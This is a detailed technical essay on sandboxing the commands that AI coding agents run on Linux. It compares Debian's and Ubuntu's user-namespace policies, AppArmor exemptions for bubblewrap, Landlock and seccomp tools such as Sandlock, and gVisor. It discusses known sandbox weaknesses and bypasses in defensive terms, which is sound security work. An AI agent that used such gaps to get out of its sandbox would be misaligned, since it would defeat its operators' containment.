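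In June 2022, Cerfon (2022) asked Debian in *Bug#1012547* to restore the old default. He listed recent kernel flaws that he believed it would have blocked, several of them discovered after bullseye came out. He objected that every user bore the risk for those who needed the feature, and suggested that programs such as bubblewrap could ask for permission during installation. Hutchings (2022) refused, answering that browsers and Flatpak rely on user namespaces, that containers are common on servers, and that the benefits are "likely to outweigh the risks, on most systems".

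"Likely" is close to the "probably" of 2020 and describes Debian's evidence better than "confident" does. The words "on most systems" also matter, because a default has to suit the typical machine, and the Debian maintainer who defended this one accepted that it might be wrong for some machines.

That October, Cerfon quoted Torvalds on letting users create their own namespaces: "I personally think it was a mistake." Torvalds thought the kernel was stuck with the feature, so he didn't propose removing it. He wanted administrators to have better controls than turning it on or off when they build a kernel.

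### The end of setuid bubblewrap

Debian 10, the last release with the old default, normally installed bubblewrap setuid. Debian 11 (bullseye) and later releases install it as an ordinary program, though an administrator who closed user namespaces could still make it setuid by hand. Setuid mode lacked some features, and Debian warned that the Flatpak version of Chromium wouldn't work there at all.

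The flaw of April 2026 ended this arrangement. Debian first declared setuid bubblewrap deprecated, and on 12 May McVittie released a version that refuses to run if it is setuid. Later in the year, the bubblewrap project removed the mode in version 0.12.0, explaining in the release notes that other changes had made it hard to support and that nearly all modern distributions now allow unprivileged user namespaces "to some extent". Debian has prepared the same version for Debian 13, its stable release, so that flaws of this kind can't return there.

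McVittie's 2024 trade-off has therefore changed. An administrator who closes user namespaces no longer risks a flaw in a setuid bubblewrap, because bubblewrap won't start. Instead, programs may fail or run without a sandbox. On a desktop, this probably strengthens the case for leaving user namespaces open, since an unsandboxed browser is worse than one with an imperfect helper. In a default container, it changes nothing, because the setuid helper couldn't have worked there.

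Two sets of kernel privilege-escalation flaws, which their finders named Copy Fail and Dirty Frag, were disclosed in spring 2026. A Debian developer then packaged temporary protections against those particular flaws as *linux-vulnerability-mitigation 20260508.2-1*, which administrators can remove once they have restarted with a fixed kernel. Debian did not change its general default of leaving user namespaces open. The edition of *bubblewrap kernel requirements* that Debian wrote after setuid bubblewrap was removed still gives 1, the open setting, as the default for all modern Debian kernels.

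Flaws that depend on user namespaces also keep turning up. One from 2026, which Debian's security tracker lists as *CVE-2026-53075*, was in the kernel's code for PPP, an old protocol for dial-up and similar connections. The kernel let a user make changes in someone else's network namespace with a capability she held only in her own user namespace. The fix makes the kernel check for the capability in the right namespace. Even a mature implementation of user namespaces therefore depends on many other parts of the kernel, such as the PPP code, to do this check correctly.

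Administrators whose machines don't need user namespaces can still disable them on Debian. Debian now recommends setting the official kernel's limit on them to zero. It has called its own switch deprecated since bullseye, although the switch still works. The limit also applies to root, so it prevents container runtimes from giving containers their own user namespaces. Debian's switch stops only ordinary users, so a runtime running as root can still do this.

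## The case for restricting them program by program: Ubuntu's choice

Debian lets every program on a machine use user namespaces by default, and its switch turns them off for all ordinary users at once. Canonical, the company that develops Ubuntu, has taken a middle course since 2023, using AppArmor to decide program by program which can make full use of user namespaces. A browser with an exemption can build its sandbox, but a document viewer without one gains no new powers. Bubblewrap fits badly into this scheme because its purpose is to start other programs, so people who run Claude Code's sandbox on Ubuntu may have to add an exemption themselves.

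### Why a switch was not enough

Ubuntu's kernel has a switch like Debian's. In *Understanding AppArmor User Namespace Restriction*, Canonical calls it a "big hammer" and considers it useful only in an emergency, because it breaks desktop environments, Flatpak, container runtimes and other software. An administrator might accept that for a few days after learning of a new kernel flaw, but is unlikely to accept it permanently on a desktop.

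In *Restricted unprivileged user namespaces are coming to Ubuntu 23.10*, Loutfi (2023) argues that disabling the feature for everyone is also unnecessary, because an exploit generally targets a specific application. Suppose an attacker takes over a document viewer with a malicious file and then needs a kernel flaw to go further. The viewer doesn't need user namespaces, so denying it access puts a good deal of kernel code out of the attacker's reach without affecting the user, and the browser can keep its sandbox. Loutfi also cites Google's finding that 44% of the exploits it saw required unprivileged user namespaces.

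This reasoning suits the document viewer better than it suits a coding agent. A package's install script runs in a shell and can start nearly any program on the machine, including those with an exemption.

### What a program gets with and without an exemption

Ubuntu's *AppArmor* explains that AppArmor's rules identify programs by file path. Under the restriction, a program that an ordinary user starts needs a profile that explicitly allows user namespaces. Programs that already hold CAP_SYS_ADMIN on the host don't need one.

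In the design for Ubuntu 23.10, the kernel refused to let a program without a profile create a user namespace. On 24.04 it creates the namespace but puts the program under a default profile that denies it every capability inside, as Johansen (2024), an AppArmor developer at Canonical, and his colleague Georgia Garcia explained on the oss-sec mailing list. A program without an exemption is now root in its namespace in name only, so it can't mount a filesystem, create a network namespace or configure traffic control. It couldn't trigger the crash that Cloudflare's engineers found, but it could still reach a bug in the code that creates user namespaces, because it can still create one.

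The milder rule spares programs that use a user namespace but don't need capabilities in it. Bubblewrap needs those capabilities for most of its setup, so the rule still affects it.

Writing a full AppArmor profile for a browser takes a lot of work, so Canonical introduced a kind of profile that allows everything and exists only to exempt a program from the restriction on user namespaces. Chrome's profile, for example, lets the program at Chrome's usual path use them. AppArmor's developers call such profiles "unconfined", which is accurate but confusing, because they use the same word for programs that have no profile.

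The exemption depends on the path, so a program loses it when installed elsewhere. Loutfi lists this among the known gaps, along with programs that have no profile. Canonical can't close the first gap by exempting more paths. If it exempted a path in a directory that ordinary users can write to, any of them could put their own program there and use the exemption. Johansen gave this answer in *Comment 5 for bug 2063976* to people who use the sandboxing tool nsjail with the Android source code. Canonical could at most ship a profile that stays inactive until someone with root privileges enables it. A coding agent that kept its own copy of bubblewrap in the user's home directory would have the same problem.

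For some time only Ubuntu had the whole scheme. The official kernel has let AppArmor profiles control the creation of user namespaces since Linux 6.7, according to *Restricted userns* (Johansen, 2024). But in October 2024 the part that restricts programs without a profile was still a Canonical patch, which hard-coded the behaviour in the kernel instead of setting it in AppArmor's policy. Johansen hoped to get a cleaner version into Linux 6.14.

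### From an option to the default

Canonical first had to find out which programs the restriction would break. Its engineers searched Ubuntu's archive for software that creates user namespaces, then checked which programs do so on behalf of an ordinary user. *Unprivileged user namespace restrictions break various applications*, a September 2023 report on Canonical's bug tracker, Launchpad, contains the results. Flatpak, Thunderbird, the container tool Podman and several dozen other programs got profiles. Docker needed none because its background service runs as root, so a developer on Ubuntu can start her outer container as before.

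Ubuntu 23.10 was released in October 2023 with the restriction available but switched off. Loutfi invited users to turn it on and report what broke, and planned to make it the default for that release after a few weeks of feedback. In December, Canonical switched it on in the development version of 24.04, as Garcia had proposed in *Enable unprivileged user namespace restrictions by default*. The change came with profiles for twelve popular applications, including Visual Studio Code, Slack, Signal, Discord and Steam. Most of the twelve came from outside Ubuntu's archive.

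Some of the programs that still broke were using user namespaces for security. Martin Pitt was testing Cockpit, a browser-based tool for administering servers, and reported under Garcia's proposal that its desktop version had stopped working. That version runs a web server and a browser inside a user namespace, and Pitt called the isolation "absolutely crucial for its security". He had a profile ready but wanted to be sure shipping it wouldn't defeat Canonical's purpose. Johansen answered that shipping it was what Canonical intended. He wrote that the project was essentially listing the known users of user namespaces at this stage. Later it would tighten the rules, turn some of the permissive profiles into real ones, and perhaps require integrity checks or the user's consent for an exemption.

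After the release of 24.04, users found more programs that lacked the exemptions they needed. OMG! Ubuntu (2024) showed Wike, a desktop reader for Wikipedia, failing with an error from bubblewrap. Canonical then prepared an update with exemptions for programs including Wike, Foliate (an e-book reader) and the Transmission file-sharing programs. Its engineers warned in Launchpad's *fixes for apparmor on noble* that more applications could still need exemptions. Johansen was also working on a notification that would let desktop users approve an exemption with a click and a password.

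In September 2025 the restriction stopped the wallpaper from loading on test versions of Ubuntu's own 25.10 live image, which runs Ubuntu without installing it. The desktop decodes images with glycin, which starts bubblewrap, and the kernel refused the user namespace altogether because it couldn't find the default profile that it applies to programs without an exemption. Johansen (2025), in *Cannot unshare userns in livecd*, suggested lifting the restriction on user namespaces for the live image and keeping a related one on changes of profile. The developers lifted the user namespace restriction two days later (Launchpad, *Cannot unshare userns in livecd*, 2025).

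### Programs that start other programs

Canonical's engineers deliberately left three programs off the list of exemptions. Two were small utilities, present on every Ubuntu system, that start any program the user chooses in a new or existing namespace. The third was bubblewrap, which comes with Ubuntu Desktop. Garcia explained that a malicious program could have one of these launchers restart it inside a user namespace, so exempting a launcher would in effect exempt every program.

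Refusing bubblewrap a user namespace can also break harmless applications that rely on it, as Wike's users found. The kernel can identify bubblewrap as the program requesting the namespace, but not the application that launched it. Exempting Wike, Foliate and other affected applications individually solves this only for the ones Canonical knows about.

In 2024 Canonical changed its approach. The update that repaired Wike was also due to add profiles for bubblewrap and one of the two utilities. The engineers tested the bubblewrap profile with Setzer, an editor for scientific documents, and with a Flatpak application cut off from the network. The profile does not seem to have reached ordinary installations quickly. In its 2025 guidance, Ubuntu still said administrators could add the bubblewrap profile by hand if it was missing, preferably only if they knew AppArmor well, and that future updates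 would distribute it.

A profile written for a launcher can set different rules for the launcher and the programs it starts. Bubblewrap is allowed to hold capabilities while it builds the sandbox, but the program inside is not. Canonical's version has a side effect that is close to ideal for a sandbox. The company notes that if someone runs the file manager as root, which it strongly advises against, the operations that go through bubblewrap lose root's privileges.

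Ubuntu now has a stronger reason to get its per-program restrictions right. According to its release notes, Ubuntu 26.04 (April 2026) switched most of the roughly 700 packages that load images through a common library to glycin, with sandboxed decoding as one benefit. If bubblewrap can't get a working user namespace, those packages lose the sandbox or fail to show the image.

### The exemption for Claude Code

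According to Anthropic, the default AppArmor policy on Ubuntu 24.04 and later prevents bubblewrap from creating the user namespaces that Claude Code's sandbox needs. The restriction can also be active when Ubuntu runs inside Windows. Anthropic's documentation asks users to check for it and, if it is active, to add a profile that exempts bubblewrap. Adding the profile requires root access, so a developer on a managed laptop may have to ask an administrator.

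In return, she gets the inner sandbox. The install script can no longer write outside the project and a few other directories, and it has no direct route to the network.

The exemption on the laptop covers bubblewrap, not Claude Code, so any program she runs can start bubblewrap and benefit from it. Anthropic states that its profile applies only to bubblewrap and not to the commands inside the sandbox. If so, a hostile program that starts bubblewrap gets a sandbox but no capabilities of its own, and most of the kernel code that the restriction was meant to protect stays out of its reach. The program can choose what bubblewrap mounts, but bubblewrap offers only a few kinds of mount and has no option for configuring traffic control or packet filters.

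If the profile also covered the programs that bubblewrap starts, every program on the laptop could get full capabilities in a user namespace by going through bubblewrap, which is what Garcia wanted to avoid. The laptop would then be roughly as open as a Debian machine is by default. Profiles that "allow bubblewrap" can differ in this respect, so an administrator should read the profile before installing it and test what a sandboxed command can do.

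With a narrow profile, this arrangement compares well with loosening a container. An AppArmor exemption can be limited to a single program, while loosening a container also gives the new permission to MCP servers and hooks. By default, bubblewrap lets a sandboxed command create a further user namespace, but the exemption can compensate by leaving the command without capabilities there too.

The exemption isn't enough for a developer who also wants the outer container. Docker's own seccomp filter and AppArmor profile still block bubblewrap, whatever the host allows. On other container systems, Ubuntu's restriction can be the obstacle. A message on the AppArmor mailing list, *Need assistance with DENIED userns_create for non-root podman inside an Incus container*, concerns someone who ran one container tool inside another on Ubuntu 24.04 and found that the inner one couldn't create its user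 namespace. The reply suggested either using a profile that gives the container access to user namespaces or turning off the restriction for the whole host. The profile is clearly better, but it covers many more programs than an exemption for bubblewrap alone.

### The findings of 2025 and Canonical's reply

In January 2025 the security firm Qualys privately told Canonical about three ways around the restriction. Canonical replied in Ubuntu's guidance that these were not security vulnerabilities. Someone who gets past the restriction can do only what most Linux distributions let every user do, and being root in a user namespace gives no extra access to the host's files. An attacker would still need a flaw in the kernel. But Canonical accepted that the findings showed limits in a protection against undiscovered kernel flaws, and promised to improve it.

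The reply is correct about what counts as a vulnerability, but it also means an administrator can't rely on the restriction as a boundary. Ubuntu 24.04 with its original settings is about as exposed as Debian to an attacker who knows how to bypass the restriction.

Canonical recommended several kinds of hardening, which together address two of the three findings:

- One setting limits how programs without a profile can move into a more permissive one.
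- Administrators can remove broad exemptions for programs whose special features they don't need. Removing the file manager's exemption, for instance, costs the user thumbnails.
- A purpose-built profile for bubblewrap can restore the thumbnails without the broad exemption.

The remaining finding had to wait for new AppArmor features.

Canonical anticipated part of the problem. Ubuntu (2023) added a note to the original specification that August, calling for a kernel change to stop malicious programs from abusing other programs' permissive profiles. Loutfi's instructions for 23.10 turned on this protection together with the main restriction. The protection then interfered with containers. In a Launchpad discussion, a problem involving LXD, Canonical's own container manager, was traced to the patch that restricts profile changes. Johansen recommended temporarily removing the patch, since its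 purpose was to block "a confinement escape" and the main restriction would work without it. By 2025, Ubuntu 24.04 had a setting for the protection, but administrators had to enable it.

Canonical promised to make the setting a default in later releases, and users' reports suggest that it has. In the forum thread *Issues in Ubuntu 26.04*, people who had upgraded in April 2026 described problems with containers run under Incus, an open-source manager similar to LXD. Software updates hung, processes couldn't stop their own child processes, and the machine eventually ran out of memory. One user traced these problems to the setting, which 26.04 enables by default. On 29 April the developer Stéphane Graber changed the Incus packages he publishes to switch it off.

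Another user complained that the official solution was "to just turn off security". Someone in the thread replied that only Ubuntu enables this setting, that it breaks nearly all container managers that combine user namespaces with AppArmor namespaces, and that LXD also turns it off when it starts. Canonical warned in its 2025 guidance that LXD disables the whole restriction on user namespaces while it runs.

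So a standard installation of Ubuntu 26.04 enforces both the restriction on user namespaces and the limit on changing profiles, but installing a container manager can undo one or both for the whole machine. A developer who installs LXD or Incus as her outer sandbox could weaken the protection of every program outside it without noticing.

### Whether the exemptions hollow out the rule

The list of exemptions is long, and most of the profiles on it don't restrict their programs at all. Canonical concedes that attackers can bypass the rule through any installed program with such a profile if it can run arbitrary code or open a shell. Each new exemption fixes one application but may also give attackers another program to use. On this view, the restriction mostly inconveniences developers of legitimate software, who must ask for an exemption, while a competent attacker uses a program that already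 has one.

Canonical replies that an attacker must first be able to start the exempted program. A program with a real AppArmor profile can start only what the profile allows, and many flaws in programs without a profile don't let an attacker open a shell. In both cases, the restriction still keeps the attacker from reaching the kernel code that user namespaces expose. An exemption for software that isn't installed does no harm. This argument gets stronger as more programs get real profiles. Ubuntu's summary of 26.04 lists many new ones since 25.04, with a warning that they may break unusual uses of the applications they confine.

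Ubuntu's approach assumes that AppArmor itself is secure. In March 2026, *AppArmor vulnerability fixes available* (Stanescu, 2026) announced fixes for nine flaws in AppArmor's kernel code, which Qualys had found and named CrackArmor. The worst consequences included the removal of security controls and local privilege escalation to root. On hosts without containers, an attacker had to use a privileged program to exploit the flaws. This wasn't necessary on hosts that ran an attacker's container images, where a container escape was also possible in theory, though nobody had demonstrated one by then. Canonical released kernel updates for all nine flaws and hardened su, the privileged program that Qualys had used. The flaws show that the code that enforces restrictions is also part of the kernel attack surface, but they don't favor Debian's policy, because Debian uses AppArmor too.

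Canonical's reply is weakest for the developer's agent, because Canonical doesn't claim to stop an attacker who has a general-purpose shell, and a coding agent gives a shell to any code it runs. The hardening in 26.04 reduces this weakness unless a container manager has switched it off. A narrow profile for bubblewrap reduces it further, but only for commands inside the sandbox. To protect the rest, such as the MCP servers and hooks, the developer would need a profile that confines the agent itself, letting it start bubblewrap but denying user namespaces to everything else it launches. Such a profile is hard to write for a program whose job is to run other people's tools.

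## The case for inner sandboxes that need no user namespaces

Landlock and seccomp filters can sandbox an ordinary user's programs without a user namespace. Debian and Ubuntu disagree about which programs may use user namespaces, but in both debates an ordinary user's sandbox is assumed to need one. An ordinary process can apply Landlock and seccomp filters to itself, and they only take rights away, so a launcher can use them inside a container whose restrictions nobody has loosened. Several sandboxing tools for AI agents now use Landlock, including nono, Fence and NVIDIA's OpenShell, according to the project's *Integrations* list.

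### How a process gives up access with Landlock

A program uses three system calls to restrict itself with Landlock. The first creates a ruleset and declares which kinds of action it governs, such as reading files, writing files or connecting to TCP ports. The second adds rules, each of which allows some of these actions on a port, or on a directory and everything beneath it. The third puts the ruleset into force, after which the kernel refuses any governed action that no rule allows.

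The process and its descendants can add further rulesets, up to 16 in all. The kernel opens a file only if every ruleset, the ordinary permission checks and any AppArmor profile all allow it. Salaün calls Landlock "purely restrictive" because it can add restrictions but can't override a denial by the other checks.

The kernel also won't accept an ordinary process's ruleset until the process gives up the ability to gain privileges by running setuid programs. Otherwise, hostile code could run a setuid program under restrictions the program's developers never expected, and perhaps cause it to misuse root privileges. An install script that calls sudo will therefore fail.

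### Which containers allow it

Docker has let containers make Landlock's three calls by default since at least August 2022 because, according to van Stijn (2022), in *[20.10 backport] seccomp updates*, programs in a container should be able to restrict their own access to files, as they already could with seccomp. containerd, another common container runtime, also allows both Landlock and seccomp in its default profile.

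The default profile for Podman in CentOS Stream 9 also allows Landlock and seccomp, but it lets ordinary processes create namespaces and mount filesystems, so Bubblewrap has fewer obstacles there and the filter protects less of the kernel. According to Kubernetes' *Restrict a Container's Syscalls with seccomp*, a pod runs without a seccomp filter unless its configuration names a profile or the administrator has turned on the default.

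The host's kernel must also support Landlock, whatever distribution is in the container. Debian, Ubuntu, Fedora and Red Hat Enterprise Linux all enable Landlock by default, but how much it can restrict depends on the kernel version. According to the Landlock project (2025), Linux 5.13 introduced the first file rules, 6.7 added rules for TCP ports, and 6.12 added limits on signals and one kind of local socket. Red Hat Enterprise Linux 9.6 has only the Landlock features introduced up to Linux 6.10.

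Operators can't yet request Landlock in a standard container's configuration. There are still open proposals to add it to runc, the program that starts most containers, and to the industry specification that runc implements. For now, the agent or its launcher has to apply Landlock from inside the container.

### Why taking rights away exposes no new kernel code

A Landlock ruleset or a seccomp filter can only take away operations that a command in the container could already perform, so the confined command can't reach kernel code that it couldn't have reached without the inner layer. The rest of the container is unchanged, and the agent's hooks and MCP servers gain no new powers.

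This rule has some exceptions. The first is that the code enforcing the restrictions can have bugs, including Landlock's checks, which run in the kernel. Salaün documents one, since fixed, in how Landlock handled directories that had moved out of a mounted part of the file tree. It could let a confined process get around part of Landlock's own restriction on files, but not reach anything the container denied it. A flaw that corrupted the kernel's memory would be worse, but hostile code in a default container can already call Landlock, so using it for an inner layer adds little risk.

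A helper that acts for the command from outside the inner layer is a larger exception, because the command can try to take it over. Some tools also have optional modes that create a user namespace, and the old conflict returns if an operator turns one on.

The inner layer blocks access to kernel code mostly through its seccomp filter. Landlock limits which files a script may open, but a script that can open any files still reaches most of the kernel's file-handling code. A seccomp filter can block access to whole parts of the kernel. For example, an inner filter that allowed only internet and local sockets would have kept an install script from reaching CVE-2026-31431, the flaw in the kernel's cryptographic interface, even before Docker blocked that interface.

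Landlock's newest rules, which cover namespaces and capabilities, can narrow the attack surface too. They matter most where the outer layer allows user namespaces, as on a Debian laptop. Salaün advises using both kinds of rule together, since either one alone leaves a way to widen the attack surface. On older kernels, a seccomp filter can block namespace creation instead.

### Sandlock's division of labour

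Wang and Zheng (2026) describe Sandlock, a sandbox that runs coding agents' commands without user namespaces. It enforces as much as possible in the kernel, using Landlock rules and seccomp filters for restrictions that can be set before a command starts, such as which directories the command may write to. A separate supervisor process makes the decisions that depend on what the command does while running.

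To run a command, Sandlock forks a child process. The child gives up the ability to gain new privileges, applies its Landlock rules and then its filter, and waits until the supervisor is ready. Before starting the command, it closes the files it inherited, except its standard input and output, because Landlock doesn't restrict files that were already open when the ruleset took effect.

An operator may want the command to connect only to a package registry. Landlock's network rules cover ports, not hosts, and a seccomp filter can't read the destination because the program keeps it in memory. But a filter can pause a call and refer it to the supervisor. If the supervisor approved the address and let the call continue, another thread of the program might change the address after the check. Sandlock's supervisor therefore copies the address, checks the copy and makes the connection itself, using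 a duplicate of the program's socket, and the original call never continues. If Sandlock can't check something without such a race, it refuses the operation.

Duplicating the socket requires a system call that containerd's profile and an older version of Docker's allow only in containers with CAP_SYS_PTRACE, a capability for inspecting other processes. CentOS's profile for Podman allows the call without that capability. In a default Docker container, Sandlock's rules for files and ports should work, but its rules for hosts probably won't unless the operator adds the call to the profile. That is a much smaller change than bubblewrap needs, and it adds little risk, because the containerd and Docker profiles already let processes trace one another on current kernels. Wang and Zheng ran their tests on a workstation, so the results don't show how Sandlock behaves inside a container.

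Sandlock requires Linux 6.12 and refuses to start on anything older. For most programs, Salaün instead recommends applying whatever restrictions the kernel supports and running anyway. That makes sense for a document viewer, which people will use with or without a sandbox. But an operator who runs a stranger's code only because it is sandboxed is better off if the sandbox refuses to start than if it runs with weaker protection without her knowledge.

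### What the measurements show

On Wang and Zheng's six-core workstation, a trivial command took about 6 ms from start to finish in Sandlock and about 300 ms in a new Docker container. An agent may run dozens of commands a minute, so starting a new container for each one would cause noticeable delays. But the developer's container is already running, and her real alternative for the inner layer is bubblewrap, which takes about 30 ms according to the paper's comparison. She would hardly notice the difference during a package installation. The better reason for her to choose Sandlock is that she can leave the container's restrictions in place.

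The supervisor adds about 35 microseconds to a short exchange over the network, which is negligible compared with a call to a language model. The Redis database ran as fast in Sandlock as without it, within the variation between runs.

The evidence on security is thinner. Wang and Zheng ran ten checks, such as trying to read a forbidden file or connect to a host that wasn't on the allowlist, and Sandlock allowed or refused each action correctly. These checks confirm that the rules work as intended, but none of them tested a deliberate attempt to break out of the sandbox.

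### What the developer gives up

Bubblewrap can use a mount namespace to hide a file from the script, whereas Landlock leaves the file in place and blocks the script from opening it. The script can still look up the file's size and date, because Landlock can't yet restrict those calls. Landlock also can't restrict changes to a file's permissions, so a script that can't read a file could still make it unreadable to the agent. A seccomp filter could block all such changes, but installers need them to make programs executable.

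Exceptions are awkward too. If a rule allows writing to the project directory, no other rule in the same ruleset can protect the Git records inside it. A second ruleset could allow writing to every other directory in the project, but then the script couldn't create files at the project's top level. Codex avoids this problem by using bubblewrap to mount the Git records read-only. Sandlock's policies can list denied paths, and Sandlock can also hold back all of a command's changes until someone approves them. Its default method for holding back changes needs no user namespace, but an alternative based on the kernel's overlay filesystem does, according to the project's own description, Multikernel's *Sandlock* (2026).

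The script also has no process namespace of its own. Landlock stops it from tracing the agent or reading the most sensitive entries in /proc, and Sandlock's supervisor filters the list of processes the script sees. But in the spring 2026 version, the option to block signals to processes outside the sandbox was off by default, so a script could shut down the agent.

Programs that build their own sandboxes may fail inside a Landlock sandbox. Once Landlock's file rules apply to a process, the kernel doesn't let it change any mounts, even in a user namespace, so neither bubblewrap nor glycin's sandboxed image decoders can run there.

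Sandlock enforces its memory and process limits through the supervisor, without control groups. It counts the memory a command requests and ends the command if the total is too high, but it misses some kinds of growth, such as that of the program's main stack. Wang and Zheng consider this enough for buggy programs and recommend control groups against deliberate attacks. The outer container can provide control groups, and if the operator has set limits on it, a hostile script might use up the resources available to the agent but not those of the whole laptop.

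Hostile code could also attack the supervisor, which runs outside the inner sandbox and reads data that the code has prepared. All of Sandlock is only about 7,000 lines of Rust, a language that prevents many memory errors, but Wang and Zheng assume that the supervisor is trustworthy. A script that took it over would probably gain the agent's access to the container, but the container's own restrictions would still apply.

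### The install script in Sandlock

Suppose the developer's agent runs the installation in Sandlock. The policy lets the installation read the system's programs and libraries, write to the project and a temporary directory, and connect to the package registry.

If her GitHub token is in a file elsewhere in the container, the install script can't open it. But many people keep tokens in environment variables, which a new process inherits from the one that started it. Landlock doesn't affect these variables, and Sandlock removes them only if the user asks for a clean environment. The script can also read her source code, because the installation needs the project directory.

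With Landlock alone, she would have to allow connections to port 443, which nearly all encrypted web traffic uses. The script could then send the source code to any server that listens on that port. On kernels up to Linux 7.0, Landlock also leaves open UDP, a protocol that programs use to look up internet names, and local sockets that programs find by file name. The Linux 7.2 kernel documentation describes rules for both. On older kernels, she should keep the control sockets of powerful services, such as Docker's, out of the container.

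When Sandlock's host rules work, the script can reach only the registry. Sandlock looks up the registry's address once, at the start, so later changes to its DNS records can't redirect the connection. But a large provider may serve many customers from one address, and Wang and Zheng warn that an attacker could be one of them. Sandlock can also filter by web host, path and type of request, but it can do this for encrypted traffic only if the command accepts a certificate that lets Sandlock read the traffic.

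It is safer to download the packages in one sandbox without running their scripts, then run the scripts in a second sandbox without network access. Sandlock can give each stage of a task its own policy, and its supervisor can withdraw network access partway through. A script can still plant hostile code in the project for a later command to run. The developer can have Sandlock hold back the changes while she looks through the list of altered files, although a package installation can change thousands of them.

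### The kernel underneath

However strict its rules, the inner layer still runs on the host's kernel. The script must be able to open files, start programs and allocate memory, so from inside Sandlock it can exploit any flaw in the kernel code that handles these operations. Wang and Zheng say Sandlock isn't meant to stop attacks that exploit kernel flaws. They write that "a microVM remains the right answer" for hostile programs from different customers on one machine.

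NVIDIA's OpenShell applies Landlock and seccomp to an agent inside a container, and NVIDIA tells customers that the Landlock rules apply even if the agent escapes the container. That is true if the agent escapes through a configuration mistake, such as a host directory accidentally mounted in the container, because the rules would still forbid access to that directory. But if the agent escapes by taking control of the kernel, it can remove the rules.

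## The case for a user-space kernel: gVisor

With Landlock and seccomp filters, an install script still makes its system calls directly to the host's kernel. gVisor handles most of those calls itself, in a program that sits between the script and the kernel. Google released gVisor as open source in 2018 and, according to gVisor's blog, is now donating it to the Cloud Native Computing Foundation, part of the Linux Foundation. Google's service for running AI-generated code uses gVisor, according to Google Cloud's *Isolate AI code execution with Agent Sandbox*. Tan, Liu and Chen (2026) report in *Scaling Agentic-RL Sandboxes to the Millions with gVisor at Tencent* that Tencent runs millions of gVisor sandboxes a day to train agents.

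gVisor also changes the nesting problem. Programs inside it can have user namespaces that the host's kernel knows nothing about.

### How the Sentry answers a system call

The developer can keep Docker and have it start her agent's container with runsc, gVisor's container runtime, instead of the usual runc. The programs in the container then run on a user-space kernel called the Sentry. The Sentry runs as an ordinary process on the host and provides the programs with a Linux interface, using its own code for system calls, memory, filesystems, networking and namespaces.

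gVisor's introduction for security researchers gives two examples. When a program asks for its own process number, the Sentry looks it up in its own table and replies without involving the host. When a program waits for data from another program through a pipe, the Sentry may have to ask the host's kernel to pause a thread until the data arrives. The Sentry writes that request itself and never passes a program's call through. If the Sentry doesn't implement a kernel feature, programs inside can't use it.

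The Sentry drops its privileges on the host before any untrusted code runs, and a seccomp filter normally stops it from starting other programs or opening network connections. Operators don't have to adjust this filter for each tool, because it only has to allow the system calls the Sentry needs. To attack the host's kernel through system calls, a hostile script would have to take over the Sentry and then exploit a kernel flaw reachable through the calls the filter still allows.

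The Sentry depends on the host for files. In gVisor's original design, a separate process called the Gofer opens files on the host and hands them to the Sentry, which can't open any itself. Exchanges between the two are slow, so in June 2023 gVisor switched its default to directfs, a faster method that gives the Sentry direct access to the container's files. gVisor's *Security Model* still states that the Sentry may not open files on the host unless directfs is on, so this restriction no longer applies by default. Operators who want it can have the Gofer perform all file operations.

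The Sentry has its own network stack and exchanges finished packets with the host through a virtual network device. An optional passthrough mode uses the host's network stack instead, which is faster for some programs. But this mode also lets the Sentry make 15 more kinds of system call to the host (gVisor, 2020), so operators who chose gVisor for security should leave it off.

### Two ways of catching the calls

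gVisor needs some way to stop a program's system calls before the host's kernel carries them out. gVisor's *Platform Guide* describes two current methods. The default since mid-2023, systrap, uses seccomp in an unusual way. Instead of refusing a call, the filter makes the kernel send the calling thread a signal, and that signal hands control to gVisor. Systrap needs no hardware support for virtualization, so it works well inside a rented virtual machine.

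The other method uses KVM, the part of Linux that runs virtual machines, and needs a processor with virtualization features. It is the fastest choice on a physical machine, but inside a virtual machine it is often slower than systrap because the virtualization is nested. Tan and colleagues preferred gVisor to microVMs partly because gVisor runs in regular virtual machines, whereas they say microVMs need physical hosts.

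### Bubblewrap inside gVisor

When bubblewrap creates a user namespace inside gVisor, the Sentry provides it. The host kernel creates no namespace for bubblewrap and gives it no capabilities.

Before the cloud company Modal let customers run Docker inside gVisor, its engineer Nguyen (2025) asked gVisor's developers, in *Giving a sandbox CAP_SYS_ADMIN*, whether granting a sandbox that capability would endanger the host. Etienne Perot, one of the developers, answered that the capability applies only to gVisor's own kernel, the Sentry. If a program inside the sandbox mounts a filesystem, the Sentry updates its internal table of mounts but leaves the host's mounts unchanged, since it has no permission to change them.

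This removes most of the conflict between the two layers. If bubblewrap needs more than the developer's container allows, she can grant the container extra capabilities without giving anything inside it power over the host. A hostile MCP server in the same container could also use those capabilities, but only on the Sentry. If it tried to configure traffic control, it would reach gVisor's network code rather than the Linux code that Cloudflare's engineers crashed.

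gVisor's guide to running Docker inside it shows how far nesting can go. Docker can build and run containers inside a gVisor sandbox, including privileged ones. It can't manage its usual packet-filtering rules there, and recent versions need an in-memory filesystem or a different storage setting. Since version 28, Docker also needs permission to write raw packets, which lets any code in the sandbox craft arbitrary network packets. Nested Docker therefore still loosens the outer sandbox somewhat, though bubblewrap shouldn't need that permission.

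gVisor's support for bubblewrap has had gaps. gVisor's *Implement /proc/sys/user/max_user_namespaces* (2024) reports that bubblewrap fails with its `--disable-userns` option because the Sentry lacks the /proc file that limits the number of user namespaces. Flatpak also fails because it uses this option by default. The report implies that bubblewrap starts without the option, but in August 2025 a gVisor contributor was still proposing to add another /proc file involved in setting up user namespaces. Bubblewrap is therefore worth testing on the deployed version of gVisor before operators rely on it.

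Losing `--disable-userns` matters less under gVisor than in an ordinary container, because a confined command that creates another user namespace reaches more of the Sentry rather than more of the host's kernel.

Inside gVisor, Landlock may be a worse choice for the inner layer than bubblewrap. In a screenshot from September 2026, gVisor reports its version to programs as Linux 4.19, which is older than the first version with Landlock. Sandlock requires Linux 6.12, so it probably won't start there. Seccomp filters do work. Perot and Chen (2026) found in *Multi-Agent gVisor Isolation (MAGI)* that Docker's default filter blocked a harmless system call from a container nested in gVisor.

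The inner sandbox now depends on the Sentry as it would otherwise depend on the host's kernel. If the install script exploits a flaw to become root throughout the gVisor sandbox, it can get past bubblewrap and read the developer's token. gVisor's *Security and Vulnerability Reporting* explains that such flaws get no CVE number by default, because the attacker is still inside the gVisor sandbox. That policy makes sense for a project meant to protect the host, but an operator who relies on an inner sandbox could follow every gVisor CVE and still miss a flaw that breaks that sandbox.

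### Separate sandboxes instead of nested ones

The developer could also run the script in a second gVisor sandbox beside the agent's. Each sandbox has its own Sentry, so a script that took over its Sentry would still be outside the agent's sandbox. According to an answer in *Running gVisor inside a docker container*, a discussion on gVisor's mailing list, containers nested within one gVisor sandbox are less isolated from each other than containers that each have their own sandbox.

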